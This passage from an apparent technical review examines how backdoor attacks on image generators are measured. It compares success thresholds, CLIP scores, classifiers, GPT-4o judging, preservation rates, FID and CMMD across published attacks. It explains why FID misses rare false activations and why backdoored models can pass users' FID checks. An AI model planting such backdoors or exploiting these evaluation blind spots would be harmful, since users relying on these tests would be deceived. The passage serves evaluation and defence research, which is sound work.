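For CIFAR-10, no successes in 3,072 outputs gives an upper limit of 0.125%. For CelebA-HQ, no successes in 768 gives 0.498%. Zhang and colleagues ran the comparison methods on only one seed. Several of those methods had no successes in 256 outputs, which gives an upper limit of about 1.5%. These limits reflect only the limited number of outputs, not the choice of 0.05 as the threshold.

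In one of their experiments, the mean and the ASR conflicted. They merged two backdoored CelebA-HQ models and triggered the backdoor whose target was a picture of a hat.

| How the models were combined or cleaned | Mean MSE | ASR at φ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Combining the two models' predictions during generation | 0.009 | 100% |
| Averaging the weights | 0.042 | 48.0% |
| Averaging, then pruning suspect neurons | 0.074 | 0% |
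| Averaging, then fine-tuning on clean images | 0.120 | 14.1% |

On average, the outputs were closer to the hat after pruning than after fine-tuning, but none of the pruned model's outputs was close enough to count as a successful attack. After fine-tuning, 36 of the 256 outputs counted. Fine-tuning is therefore the better defence by mean MSE, but pruning is better by ASR.

Similar mean MSEs can also accompany very different success rates across papers. In *UIBDiffusion*, Han, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested an older kind of near-invisible trigger for comparison with their own and found a mean MSE of 0.092 and an ASR of 43.75%. One of the merging methods that Zhang and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 had a mean of 0.090 for a cat target, but an ASR of 0%. InviBackdoor's mean of 0.095 could therefore correspond to either success rate.

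An output that misses the target may still be abnormal. After Zhang and colleagues applied their own method on CIFAR-10, the ASR for the hat was 0% and the mean MSE was 0.2406 in all 24 combinations of attack, merging scenario and seed. Varied pictures from different models would not have mean MSEs that match to four decimal places, so the models probably returned almost the same image each time, perhaps a blank one. Chou and colleagues had measured a similar MSE, 0.241, for a clean CIFAR-10 model with a hat target. The 0% ASR shows that the hat did not appear, but a user who accidentally triggered the backdoor might still not get a usable picture.

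### Why success rates from different papers do not compare

A generator's ASR, unlike a classifier's, depends on φ and means little without it. Raising φ from 0.01 to 0.05 increased Model B's ASR from 0% to 100% with no change to the model. *TooBad* reports an ASR above 85% on CIFAR-10 at a poison rate of 0.5%. Han and colleagues report 100% for their own trigger at a poison rate of 5%, and 56% for VillanDiffusion at the same rate. Figures from the two papers are comparable only if both use the same φ.

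Even the same threshold φ can vary in strictness, because some programs store pixel values from 0 to 1 and others from −1 to 1. The second scale doubles every difference and so quadruples every MSE. A threshold of 0.05 on the second scale is therefore as strict as 0.0125 on the first.

How strict an MSE threshold is also depends on the target. In the experiments by Chou and colleagues, the clean model's MSE was 0.106 for "corner", 0.241 for a hat and 0.338 for a shoe. To pass a threshold of 0.05, an output has to reduce that error by about half for "corner" but by about 85% for the shoe. An extreme case is a target with a white square of 4 × 4 pixels on a black background of 32 × 32. A completely black output has an MSE of 0.016, so it would pass without containing any of the square.

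Reporting φ, the pixel scale and the clean model's score would solve much of this problem. Reporting the individual distances as well would let readers calculate the ASR at any threshold.

### What a pixel comparison takes for granted

An evaluator needs the target picture to compute any of these measures. Researchers have it because they planted the backdoor themselves. Wang and Kantarcioglu note that only the attacker uses such measures, and in the scenario that Chou and colleagues describe, the attacker checks that the MSE is low enough before releasing the model. MSE and SSIM therefore measure how well an attack works in an experiment, but a user who does not know that a target exists cannot use them to check whether a downloaded model has a backdoor.

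Both measures also require the payload to be in exactly the right place. Suppose the target is a white square of 8 × 8 pixels on a black background of 32 × 32. Moving the square one pixel to the side gives an MSE of 0.016, which passes at a threshold of 0.05 and fails at 0.01, although few viewers would notice the change. Moving it eight pixels gives an MSE of 0.125, twice the 0.0625 that results from leaving the square out. SSIM does not solve this, because it compares windows at the same position.

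SSIM is more tolerant of changes in brightness. If every value in an output is 0.25 higher than in the target, the MSE is 0.0625 and the output fails at a threshold of 0.05. In a window whose mean brightness rises from 0.40 to 0.65 in this way, contrast and structure are unchanged, so SSIM falls only to about 0.89. An attacker who wanted viewers to recognise an offensive image or a company's logo would probably accept either the brighter copy or the displaced one.

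Each input must also have one correct picture, though that picture can differ from input to input. When Salem and colleagues made an autoencoder return the inverse of the user's image, a program could compute the correct output for each input and measure how far the actual output was from it.

If the target is "a cat" and not one particular picture of a cat, there is no such reference. The evaluator could choose one cat picture and measure the distance from that, but an excellent picture of a different cat would score about as badly as many pictures of other things. Averaging over many reference cats would not help. If X and Y are two cat pictures drawn independently from the target set, and σ² is the variance of the set, averaged over all pixel values, then

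average MSE(X, Y) = 2σ²

The pixel-by-pixel average of all the cats would be a blur, but its average MSE from the pictures in the set is only σ². A model that drew perfect, varied cats would therefore have twice the MSE of one that drew that blur every time. Lin and colleagues use MSE for fixed images and for patches, whose pixels the attacker also chooses, but not for objects or styles.

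## Judging whether an object, style or patch has appeared

When the target is an object or a style, an evaluator has no reference picture to compare with, so each output has to be checked for the target itself. Researchers mainly use four methods. The CLIP score measures how well a picture matches a text. Some papers train a classifier for one particular payload, and others use an existing classifier. More recent work questions a vision-language model, which processes images and text together. The choice of method matters because two of them rank the same pair of attacks in opposite orders.

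Suppose the prompt is "three black dogs on the beach", the trigger is present, and the attacker wants cats in place of dogs. The backdoored model might return any of these pictures:

- three black cats on a beach
- one ginger cat on a sofa
- two black cats and a black dog on a beach

Most people would call the three black cats a success. The picture of the ginger cat contains the target but none of the details the user asked for, and the mixed picture still contains one dog.

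### Comparing the picture with a text

CLIP is a pair of neural networks, one for images and one for text. Its developers trained them on captioned pictures so that a picture and its caption get similar vectors. If u is the vector for an output and v the vector for a text, then

CLIP score = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

This is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Many papers multiply it by 100.

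In *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning*, Zhai, Pu and colleagues (2023) computed the score twice for each triggered output, first against the target text ("three black cats on the beach" in the example) and then against the original prompt. If the attack works, the first score should be high and the second low. The second score helps identify the mixed picture, since the remaining dog should keep that picture fairly close to the original prompt.

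A CLIP score means little by itself, because an ordinary picture of three black dogs on a beach already matches most of a target text that asks for cats instead. Zhai et al. therefore also scored the images a clean model generated from the target text, which shows roughly how high a perfect attack would score. Suppose ordinary dog pictures average 22 against the cat text, and the clean model's cat pictures average 28. An attack that averages 25 is halfway between the two. As with a mean MSE, the average does not show whether the attack produced perfect cats half the time or a mix of cat and dog every time.

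The score also measures how well the picture matches the whole target text. The ginger cat matches one word and misses the number, the colour and the beach, so it could easily score lower than a picture of three black dogs that shows no payload. The mixed picture matches nearly all of the text and would probably score well. CLIP is poor at counting, so a picture of two cats may score about the same as a picture of three.

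### Training a classifier for one payload

To count how often their attack, BadT2I, succeeded, Zhai and colleagues trained classifiers to detect its effects. The attack fine-tunes Stable Diffusion 1.4 so that an invisible character in the prompt changes the image. One version puts a fixed patch in the upper left, a second replaces one object with another, and a third adds a style. Most of the classifiers' training images came from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs with captions and object labels.

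| Target | Images used to train the classifier | Classifier's accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | COCO photographs with and without the patch pasted on | Over 95% | 97.8%, 88.5% and 98.8% for three different patches |
| Object | COCO photographs of one object or the other | Over 90% | 65.8% for dog to cat, 73.0% for motorbike to bicycle |
| Style | A clean model's pictures, with and without the style in the prompt | Over 95% | 75.7% for black-and-white photo, 60.1% for watercolour, 64.9% for oil painting |

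An accuracy of 90% sounds reassuring, but it leaves a lot of room for error in the ASR. If p is the true success rate, s the share of real successes that the classifier detects, and f the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes, then

measured ASR = s · p + f · (1 − p)

Suppose the dog-and-cat classifier is 90% accurate on equal numbers of dogs and cats. If all its mistakes are missed cats, s is 0.8 and f is 0, and the measured 65.8% corresponds to a true rate of 82%. If all its mistakes are dogs labelled as cats, s is 1 and f is 0.2, and the true rate is 57%. The same calculation for motorbikes gives a range of 66% to 91%. The ranges overlap so much that classifier errors alone could explain the seven-point gap between the two object attacks.

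These accuracies were also measured on the kind of image each classifier was trained on. The object classifier was trained on photographs, in which an animal is either a dog or a cat, but a backdoored generator may draw a cat's ears on a dog's head. The classifier can only answer "dog" or "cat", so it has to give one of those labels to the mixed animal, and even to an empty beach. The style classifier was at least trained on pictures from the same generator. But its watercolour examples were whatever the clean model drew when asked for watercolour, and any that looked like photographs would have been mislabelled.

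Patches are the easiest payload for a classifier to detect, because their design and position never change. They also seem to be the easiest for the generator to learn. The patch attack converged after about 2,000 training steps, and the object and style attacks after about 8,000. Zhai and her co-authors found that the trigger had most influence on the area of the patch in the patch attack, on the features that distinguish a cat from a dog (such as the nose, whiskers and ears) in the object attack, and on the whole picture in the style attack. A classifier that judges objects or styles therefore has to recognise something that varies from picture to picture, which probably explains some of the lower scores.

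When Zhai and her co-authors put all three backdoors in one model, each with its own trigger word, the success rates hardly changed. They were 98.1% for the patch, 61.8% for dog to cat and 72.9% for the black-and-white style. In a case not counted in these rates, a triggered prompt for a puppy produced a kitten, although the word "puppy" never appeared in the attack's training data. An ASR computed only on prompts that contain "dog" does not measure how far the backdoor extends to related words.

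### Borrowing a classifier

Training a new classifier to detect each payload takes work, and each paper ends up with its own. EvilEdit (2024) presents an attack that directly changes a model's cross-attention weights. It scores the attack with a ready-made vision transformer (ViT), a common type of image classifier, instead of training a new one. Anyone can download the same classifier and repeat the measurement.

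The drawback is that the evaluator doesn't choose the labels. These classifiers usually learn the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. ImageNet has categories for more than a hundred dog breeds but only a handful for domestic cats, and none for cats in general. The evaluator therefore has to decide which labels count as "cat", and a black cat of no particular breed may not fit any of them well.

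An evaluator who checks only the top label will also miss some clearly visible cats. ImageNet has a seashore category, so a classifier could reasonably label the three black cats "seashore" and the ginger cat on the sofa "tabby", and the better attack would count as the failure. The classifier is mostly useless for judging styles and patches, because ImageNet has no label for a watercolour or an attacker's logo.

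### Asking a vision-language model

Lin and colleagues needed a judge that could handle every kind of target, because their benchmark compares nine attacks and four defences. They chose GPT-4o, a vision-language model from OpenAI. Scoring one picture for "three black dogs on the beach" takes three steps:

1. Separate what the attacker wants to change from the rest of the prompt. The dogs should become cats, which leaves the number, the colour and the beach.
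2. Ask whether the target is in the picture. For dog to cat, this means asking whether the picture shows cats.
3. Ask whether the rest of the prompt is still there, meaning that there are three animals, that they are black, and that they are on a beach.

The second step gives the ASR, and the third gives the preservation rate, the share of the prompt's other content that still appears in triggered images. If picture i keeps kᵢ of the mᵢ other details in its prompt, then for n pictures

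preservation rate = (1/n) · Σᵢ (kᵢ / mᵢ)

The pictures of the three black cats and the ginger cat both count as successes, but the first keeps all three details and the second keeps none. Whether the mixed picture counts depends on the wording of the question. A judge should answer yes if asked whether there is a cat, but no if asked whether cats have replaced the dogs. It is also unclear whether the mixed picture keeps the number, because it has three animals but only two cats.

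Classifier backdoors have no equivalent of a preservation rate, because a classifier returns only one label, and once the attacker changes it there is no other output to preserve. In a generator, an attack can reach 100% ASR and still produce a picture that any user would reject at a glance.

A vision-language judge is flexible because the evaluator can change the question, but this also makes its results harder to reproduce. Two laboratories that use the same model but word the question differently are not making the same measurement. Even with the same wording, their results may differ if the company behind the model has updated it in the meantime. The abstract of Lin and colleagues' 2025 NeurIPS paper describes their method as based on multimodal large language models in general. That is reasonable for a method, but any particular ASR is specific to the model and questions used to measure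 it.

### Five attacks that turn dogs into cats

The benchmark's results for replacing dogs with cats in Stable Diffusion 1.5 show how much the ASR leaves out. Rickrolling, a 2022 attack by Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting, retrains only the text encoder. Two others adapt personalisation methods, which normally teach a generator a new subject from a few pictures. One uses textual inversion, which learns a vector for a new word, and the other uses DreamBooth, which fine-tunes the model. Lin and colleagues had GPT-4o score all five attacks. The last column of the table is calculated from the two before it.

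| Attack | ASR | Preservation rate, all triggered pictures | Possible preservation rate, successes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | 96.8% | 5.5% | 2% to 6% |
| Textual inversion | 88.7% | 30.3% | 21% to 34% |
| EvilEdit | 61.1% | 85.3% | 76% to 100% |
| DreamBooth | 51.3% | 60.2% | 22% to 100% |
| BadT2I, object version | 40.3% | 82.2% | 56% to 100% |

By ASR alone, Rickrolling is clearly the best attack, but it keeps almost nothing else from the prompt, so most of its successes must resemble the ginger cat on the sofa. The version in the table makes the text encoder treat any triggered prompt as one prompt of the attacker's choice. If that prompt mentions only a cat, the number, the colour and the beach never reach the part of the model that draws the picture. Rickrolling is designed to replace the whole prompt, so losing these details is not a malfunction. EvilEdit has a different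 target, though both targets are called "dog to cat".

The preservation rate can mislead in the other direction, because it includes the pictures in which the attack failed. Those are often normal pictures of three black dogs on a beach, with every other detail kept. A model with no backdoor would have an ASR near zero and an excellent preservation rate. The object version of BadT2I came close to this in Stable Diffusion 2.0, with an ASR of 8.3% and a preservation rate of 92.0%.

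What an evaluator really wants to know is how much the successful pictures keep. The two published rates put limits on this. Let a be the ASR, p the preservation rate over all triggered pictures, and c the preservation rate among successes. The failed pictures keep somewhere between none and all of their other details, so

(p − (1 − a)) / a ≤ c ≤ p / a

and c cannot be below 0 or above 1. For EvilEdit, the successes must have kept at least 76% of the other details on average, even if every failed picture kept all of them. For Rickrolling they kept at most 6%. So the contrast between these two attacks is real and does not depend on what happened in the failures.

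The limits are much less informative for the weaker attacks. DreamBooth's successes could have kept anywhere from a fifth to all of the other details. For BadT2I in Stable Diffusion 2.0, the range is 3% to 100%, so its preservation rate of 92.0% is almost no evidence of how much it preserved in the few pictures where it did produce a cat. Evaluators could avoid the problem by reporting the preservation rate for successes separately, since they already have the answers for each picture.

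### Why the ranking reverses

Lin and colleagues also computed CLIP scores against the target text. EvilEdit had the highest score of the object attacks, 26.68, compared with 23.88 for Rickrolling. But Rickrolling's ASR, as measured by GPT-4o, was more than 35 points higher than EvilEdit's, so which attack appears more successful depends on the metric.

The most likely explanation is that the CLIP score combines the two things that GPT-4o scored separately. If the target text mentions three black cats and a beach, both the cats and the beach raise a picture's score. EvilEdit keeps the beach but sometimes fails to produce the cats, while Rickrolling nearly always produces a cat but loses the beach. Both rankings are valid because attackers have different goals. An attacker who needs the dogs gone, even if the rest of the picture is lost, would choose Rickrolling, and one who hopes that users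 will accept the picture would choose EvilEdit.

The ready-made classifier and GPT-4o give different results even on whether a cat is present. The classifier counted 37.1% of EvilEdit's outputs as successes, while GPT-4o counted 61.1%. If both were given the same pictures, their results must have differed on at least 24 in every 100. The classifier may have missed cats that shared the picture with other things, as in the seashore example, or cats that did not look like any breed it was trained to recognise. GPT-4o may also have wrongly counted animals that were only partly cats. The totals don't show how much each kind of error contributed to the gap.

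### Patches and styles

Style and patch targets need not contradict the prompt, and on the whole the attacks that use them keep more of it. These are GPT-4o's results for Stable Diffusion 1.5:

| Attack | Target | ASR | Preservation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I, patch version | Patch | 99.6% | 89.7% |
| BiBadDiff | Patch | 34.1% | 25.7% |
| Rickrolling, style version | Style | 96.3% | 65.9% |
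| BadT2I, style version | Style | 91.3% | 90.7% |

The style version of Rickrolling is far less destructive than the object version, with a preservation rate of 65.9% compared with 5.5%. It changes one attribute of the user's prompt instead of replacing the whole prompt. It still does more damage than BadT2I, which has an ASR only five points lower. The bounds on preservation among successful attacks are narrow enough to be useful here, at between 65% and 68% of the other details for Rickrolling and at least 90% for BadT2I.

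BiBadDiff, an attack that works only by poisoning the training data, seems to have failed on both counts, but its low preservation rate probably has little to do with the trigger. GPT-4o scored the same model at only 19.5% for following clean prompts, so the model was bad at drawing what users asked for even without the trigger. EvilEdit's score on clean prompts was 83.0%, close to its preservation rate of 85.3%. A preservation rate is evidence of damage by the trigger only if it is well below the same model's score on clean prompts.

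BadT2I's patch attack does well with both GPT-4o and the classifiers that Zhai and colleagues trained as judges. The dog-to-cat attack scored 65.8% with the trained classifier and 40.3% with GPT-4o. The style attacks scored between 60.1% and 75.7% with the trained classifier, depending on the style, and 91.3% with GPT-4o. The judges may not account for all of the difference, because the training runs were separate and the models differed slightly, with Zhai and colleagues using Stable Diffusion 1.4. Zhai and colleagues concluded from their figures that text-to-image models are more vulnerable to patches than to changes of object or style. GPT-4o's figures support this for objects, but the gap between patches and styles shrinks to about eight points.

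Patches allow a further check, because the evaluator has the exact image that should appear. Zhai and her co-authors generated pictures for 1,000 captions and computed the MSE in the patch area only. That area is 128 pixels square, a sixteenth of a 512-by-512 picture, so an MSE over the whole picture would mostly have measured the rest of the scene. Combining the MSE with a vision-language judge is more informative than using either alone. The judge can accept a patch that is slightly too bright or a few pixels out of place, which would fail a strict pixel threshold, but it may miss a small or faint patch that the MSE would register.

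Other papers measure success differently. *BadBlocks* (2025), which attacks Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 2.1 and Realistic Vision, evaluates the ASR with SSIM and LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look to people. Both measures compare two images, so every output needs a reference. An output close to its reference has a high SSIM but a low LPIPS. Comparing the success rates of *BadBlocks* and EvilEdit therefore does not show which attack is stronger.

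### Checking the judges against people

Only people looking at the pictures could settle whether 37.1% or 61.1% is nearer the truth for EvilEdit. The accuracies that Zhai and colleagues report for their classifiers are a partial check, because people had labelled the objects in the COCO photographs and the researchers had pasted in the patches themselves. But these accuracies were measured on ordinary photographs and constructed examples, so they do not show how often the classifiers would agree with a person about a backdoored model's outputs, which is where the doubtful cases are.

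Such a check can be small. If people labelled 200 triggered outputs and the judge's labels matched theirs on 180, the 95% Wilson interval for agreement would run from 85% to 93%. That would be precise enough to reveal an error as large as the gap between GPT-4o and the ViT.

It matters which pictures they label, however. Suppose a judge finds the target in 96.8% of Rickrolling's outputs and a human rater finds it in 95%. Even if their answers were completely unrelated, they would agree on

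0.968 × 0.95 + 0.032 × 0.05 ≈ 92%

of the pictures. High agreement on a very successful attack is therefore weak evidence that the judge is any good. A better sample would include many pictures from attacks that work about half the time, some from clean models, and as many half-cats as the researchers can find. It should also have more than one rater per picture. If people cannot agree on whether a faded photograph counts as black and white, no automatic judge can be right about it, and the target itself needs a tighter definition.

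Adding a second automatic judge takes less work than human checking, but it only tests whether the judges agree. Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, studied triggers that make a generator add nudity or violence to harmless scenes. For nudity they used both NudeNet, a specialised detector, and InstructBLIP, a vision-language model. If the two judges agree, the result probably does not depend on a quirk of either one, but they could still share a mistake that a person would notice, such as treating bare shoulders on a beach as nudity.

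### How often a clean model shows the payload

The clean model's own rate can matter more for some prompts than for others, as the attack by Briglia and colleagues shows. They tested Stable Diffusion 2.1 and two newer generators, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1. They made pictures with and without the backdoor active, then asked InstructBLIP whether each picture contained nudity, or violence, and required a one-word answer of yes or no. The table gives some of the results for nudity. The COCO set has 10,481 prompts, MMA has 463 and Ring-a-Bell has 44.

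| Generator | Prompts | "Yes" without the backdoor | "Yes" with the backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | COCO | 0.3% | 19.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | COCO | 0.6% | 46.9% |
| FLUX.1 | COCO | 0.8% | 90.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | MMA | 2.4% | 68.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Ring-a-Bell | 22.7% | 77.3% |

On the COCO prompts, the judge almost never found nudity in ordinary pictures, so nearly all of the 90.5% for FLUX.1 is due to the backdoor. Briglia and her co-authors suggest that the newer generators are more susceptible because they have an additional, more expressive text encoder. The comparison is consistent with that, but the three generators also differ in many other ways.

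The Ring-a-Bell prompts all describe safe scenes, but InstructBLIP labelled 10 of the 44 pictures made without the backdoor as containing nudity. Either the clean model drew nudity that nobody had asked for, or InstructBLIP mislabelled pictures that contained none. The baseline is useful because it includes both kinds of error. In either case, the 77.3% overstates the backdoor's effect, as the 80.8% did for the dark-skinned doctors.

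There is more than one way to correct for this. The simplest is to subtract the clean rate b from the triggered rate r, as Briglia and her co-authors do. Another is to ask what share of the remaining pictures, those that would otherwise have scored "no", the backdoor changed:

(r − b) / (1 − b)

This version assumes that the backdoor never turns a "yes" into a "no". For Stable Diffusion 2.1, the choice of measure affects which prompt set seems more vulnerable. The raw rate is higher on Ring-a-Bell than on MMA (77.3% against 68.0%), but the difference from the clean rate is higher on MMA (65.6 points against 54.5). As a share of the remaining pictures, the Ring-a-Bell figure is higher again (71% against 67%). None of these orderings is reliable with only 44 prompts, since the 95% Wilson interval for the Ring-a-Bell baseline alone runs from 13% to 37%.

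A yes-or-no question about the payload also leaves out what a preservation rate would measure. The 90.5% for FLUX.1 would be the same whether the backdoor kept each picture's original scene or replaced every scene with the same nude figure. Briglia and colleagues show example pictures in which the setting survives, but these examples don't show how often that happens.

A clean baseline is only fair if the clean model gets the same prompts as the backdoored one, including the trigger, because the trigger may change the image even without a backdoor. An unfamiliar Cyrillic letter can make the text encoder split a word into odd tokens, and an ordinary phrase such as "I like this photo." may make the image look more photographic. Some COCO captions also already include the target style, since they begin with "a black and white photo of".

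The clean model can also supply an upper reference point. If the judge recognises a watercolour in only 80% of the clean model's images when the prompt explicitly requests one, a backdoor with an ASR of 60% is three-quarters as successful as a direct request. Zhai and colleagues gave an upper reference of this kind for their CLIP scores, but their table of success rates has no figure for a clean model, with or without the style in the prompt. Their 60.1% for watercolour could therefore reflect a mediocre attack measured by an accurate judge, or a nearly perfect attack on a model that seldom produces a convincing watercolour even when the prompt requests one.

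## Measuring whether the generator still works normally

A backdoored model also has to pass as a normal one when the trigger is absent. For a classifier, clean accuracy tests this by checking every answer. If a backdoored classifier wrongly gives the target label to 10 of 10,000 clean test images, its clean accuracy falls by 0.1 percentage points, and the tester can list the ten images. The usual measure for generators, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), compares two sets of images as a whole rather than checking each image. It can therefore miss false activation, where the payload appears without the trigger.

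### What FID compares

To compute FID, a program passes real and generated images through Inception, a network that learned to classify photographs, and records 2,048 features for each image. It then reduces each set of images to a mean vector μ and a covariance matrix Σ. With r for the real images and g for the generated ones,

FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

The first part is the squared distance between the two averages. It grows if, for example, all the generated pictures are too blurry. The second part compares how the features vary, individually and together, in the two sets. Tr means the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries. If there were only one feature, with standard deviations σ_r and σ_g, this part would be (σ_r − σ_g)². A generator that drew the same average face every time would do well on the first part but badly on the second, because its σ_g would be zero.

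The FID formula does not include prompts. If a text-to-image model drew a beach for "three black dogs" and three black dogs for "a beach", swapping the two pictures would correct both mistakes and leave the FID unchanged.

### Why rare false activation barely changes it

Suppose that one clean output in 1,000 is the attacker's target image, and that the other outputs match the real images perfectly. Suppose also that the target's squared distance from the average image is 400 in feature space, so it lies 20 units away, and that normal images have a variance of 1 in that direction. The false activations then have two effects:

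- The mean moves by 0.001 × 20 = 0.02, which adds 0.02² = 0.0004 to the FID.
- The variance rises from 1 to about 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.999 × 400 ≈ 1.399, which adds (√1.399 − 1)² ≈ 0.033.

The FID rises by only about 0.03. Most of the FIDs that Lin and colleagues report for backdoored versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 are near 18, so nobody would notice the increase. An evaluator who knows the target could instead search 10,000 clean outputs for near-copies of it, and would expect to find ten. The table repeats the calculation for other rates.

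| Clean outputs that show the target | Rise in FID | Expected copies in 10,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0004 | 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.03 | 10 |
| 1 in 100 | 1.5 | 100 |
| 1 in 10 | 30 | 1,000 |

When a backdoor activates rarely, FID rises roughly with the square of the activation rate, while the number of copies is proportional to the rate itself. FID is therefore reasonable for detecting a backdoor that activates all the time but very poor for detecting one that activates occasionally.

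The exact figures depend on the assumed distances. If normal images had a variance of only 0.1 in the target's direction, one false activation in 1,000 would raise the FID by 0.15. Even with a variance of almost zero, the FID would rise by no more than 0.4.

Evaluators often generate 10,000 clean outputs to compute the FID, so searching those outputs for copies of the target picture takes little extra work. But evaluators need to have the target picture to do this.

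### Backdoored models that score better than clean ones

Chou and colleagues found that a backdoored model can even have a lower FID than the clean model it came from. These are the results of their eyeglasses attack, which makes a face generator draw a cat:

| Poison rate | FID, clean outputs | Mean MSE from the cat, triggered outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (clean model) | 8.43 | 0.385 |
| 20% | 7.43 | 0.0033 |
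| 30% | 7.25 | 0.00026 |
| 50% | 7.51 | 0.000017 |

All three backdoored models draw the cat almost perfectly and have better FIDs than the clean model. The face results come from single training runs, but the improvement is larger on CIFAR-10, where most results are averages of three runs. The clean CIFAR-10 model had an FID of 14.83, while the versions backdoored with a stop sign as the trigger scored between 7.2 and 8.9 for all five targets and at every poison rate from 5% to 90%. A plain grey box did more damage as a trigger, raising the FID to 55.4 for one target at a poison rate of 90%.

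The pictures probably improved because the backdoored models had extra training on the original images, which the clean model in the comparison did not, rather than because of the backdoor itself. The models that Chou and colleagues trained from scratch support this explanation, since their FIDs ranged from 18.0 to 31.7, all worse than the public model's 14.83.

*VillanDiffusion*, a later paper by the same three researchers, reports an attack that failed completely on a latent diffusion model of faces fine-tuned at a poison rate of 30%. The triggered outputs were as far from the target as the clean model's, with a mean MSE of 0.384. Yet the FID still improved from 23.35 to 17.93 with one of the samplers tested. Since the attack failed, a working backdoor cannot have caused that improvement.

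The best control would be a clean model with the same amount of extra training on clean images. Chou and colleagues trained one for CIFAR-10. They report its FID as about 28.59 and call this better than the original model's 14.83. A higher FID is worse, so either the number or the description is wrong, and the control is inconclusive.

Whatever the cause, the result matters because the user in Chou and colleagues' scenario decides whether to accept a model by its FID. A backdoored face model with an FID of 7.25 would pass even if the user compared it with the clean original. But the attacker doesn't need such a good score, because they can truthfully announce the backdoored model's own FID, and the user's test will confirm it.

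The choice of sampler can also decide whether a model passes. In the failed attack on the latent diffusion model, the backdoor-trained weights scored better than the clean ones with the UniPC sampler (17.93 against 23.35, where lower is better) but worse with DPM-Solver++ (33.43 against 28.32). A user who tested with a different sampler from the supplier's could reject a good model or accept a worse one.

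The test does catch some careless attacks. When Lin and colleagues repeated the eyeglasses attack at a poison rate of 50%, they got an FID of 57.43, compared with 7.51 in the original paper. They trained for 50 epochs instead of 100 and suggest that the attack needs more training. On CIFAR-10, the FIDs of the four attacks without text prompts ranged from 13.50 for VillanDiffusion to 58.19 for InviBackdoor, so a user who looked only at clean outputs could have grounds to reject InviBackdoor.

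Papers in 2026 still commonly assume that users decide whether to accept a generator by its FID. *BadRSSD* assumes that they rely on FID and the Inception Score, which uses the same kind of classifier to reward recognisable, varied pictures. In its experiments on faces, the FID rose by 9.5%, from 37.9 to 41.5, as the poison rate went from 0% to 50%. The paper calls this increase minimal, but whether a user would agree depends on the score they had been told to expect.

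### FID's general weaknesses, and a proposed replacement

FID also has problems unrelated to backdoors. One is that the score depends on the number of images. A covariance matrix for 2,048 features has about two million distinct entries, and random errors in estimating them increase the score. Suppose a perfect generator has independent features, each with a variance of 0.05, and the evaluator knows the real images' statistics exactly. The true FID is zero, but the expected score would be about 5 with 10,000 generated images and about 1 with 50,000. The error also depends on how varied a model's outputs are, so using the same number of images for two models does not entirely remove the problem.

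Lin and colleagues used 10,000 generated images. The experiments with text triggers in *VillanDiffusion* used 3,000 captions for faces and a set of 833 captioned Pokémon pictures. FIDs from these experiments are not comparable, even if everything else is the same.

A second weakness is that the features come from Inception, which learned to tell apart the categories of ImageNet, none of which is for human faces. It had little reason to learn features that do not help with that task. A backdoor that changes a doctor's skin colour or expression could therefore have little effect on the FID even if viewers see a large difference. Some researchers keep the formula but take the features from a newer network, such as DINOv2, which learned from images without category labels.

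The formula also treats each set of features as if it followed a normal (Gaussian) distribution, which its mean and covariance describe completely. Real features do not follow one, so the FID can miss problems such as false activation. In the earlier example, the target lies 20 units from the average and appears once in 1,000 outputs. If the ordinary outputs had a variance of 0.6 in that direction instead of 1, and an average 0.02 too low, the occasional target images would bring both the mean and the variance to the right values, and this direction would add nothing to the FID.

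In *Rethinking FID* (2024), Jayasumana and colleagues proposed a replacement called CMMD, which takes its features from CLIP and does not assume a normal distribution. It uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares images in pairs. If x and x′ are real images and y and y′ generated ones, then

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

where E is the average over random pairs and k is a similarity that falls from 1 towards 0 as the features of two images move apart. If the generated images resemble the real ones as much as each set resembles itself, the result is zero. The estimate has no systematic error from sample size, which makes it more suitable than FID for small sets.

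CMMD is no better at revealing rare false activation, however. If a share p of the outputs is the target and the rest are perfect, every difference between the two distributions shrinks by a factor of p, so

MMD²(model) = p² · MMD²(a model that always outputs the target)

If the backdoor activates without its trigger once in 1,000 images, the score is a millionth of what it would be if the model produced only the target. This happens because one number summarises all the generated images, and better features do not solve it.

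### When clean prompts produce the target

*VillanDiffusion* also measures how far the clean outputs are from the target, which FID does not. The researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on the Pokémon pictures and left its text encoder unchanged. They tried ten triggers, each a word, phrase or set of symbols added to the caption. The table gives some results for a target picture called "hacker". An output counts as close to the target if its MSE is below a fixed threshold.

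| Trigger | FID, clean captions | Clean outputs close to the target | Triggered outputs close to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (apparently the clean model) | 49.94 | 24.4% | 29.2% |
| "latte coffee" | 56.88 | 4.4% | 100% |
| "fedora" | 63.31 | 11.6% | 100% |
| "@@@@" | 93.69 | 29.3% | 99.6% |
| "cat" | 155.02 | 64.7% | 90.4% |
| "anonymous" | 183.95 | 77.9% | 88.4% |

The third column can't be read directly as the false activation rate, which would be about 4% for "latte coffee" and 78% for "anonymous". The model in the first row apparently has no backdoor, but 24.4% of its outputs count as close, so the threshold must accept many pictures that are not the target. The 4.4% for "latte coffee" may therefore include no real false activations. The first row is also a doubtful baseline, because its figures are identical in the table for another target, a picture of a cat, and the distances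 to two different pictures would hardly ever match so exactly.

The average distances give a way to check the figure for "anonymous". With "latte coffee", the mean MSE was 0.166 for clean outputs and 0.005 for triggered ones. With "anonymous", it was 0.050 for clean outputs. If those outputs were a mixture of ordinary pictures and good copies of the target, with the same average distances as for "latte coffee", the share of copies would be

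(0.166 − 0.050) / (0.166 − 0.005) ≈ 72%

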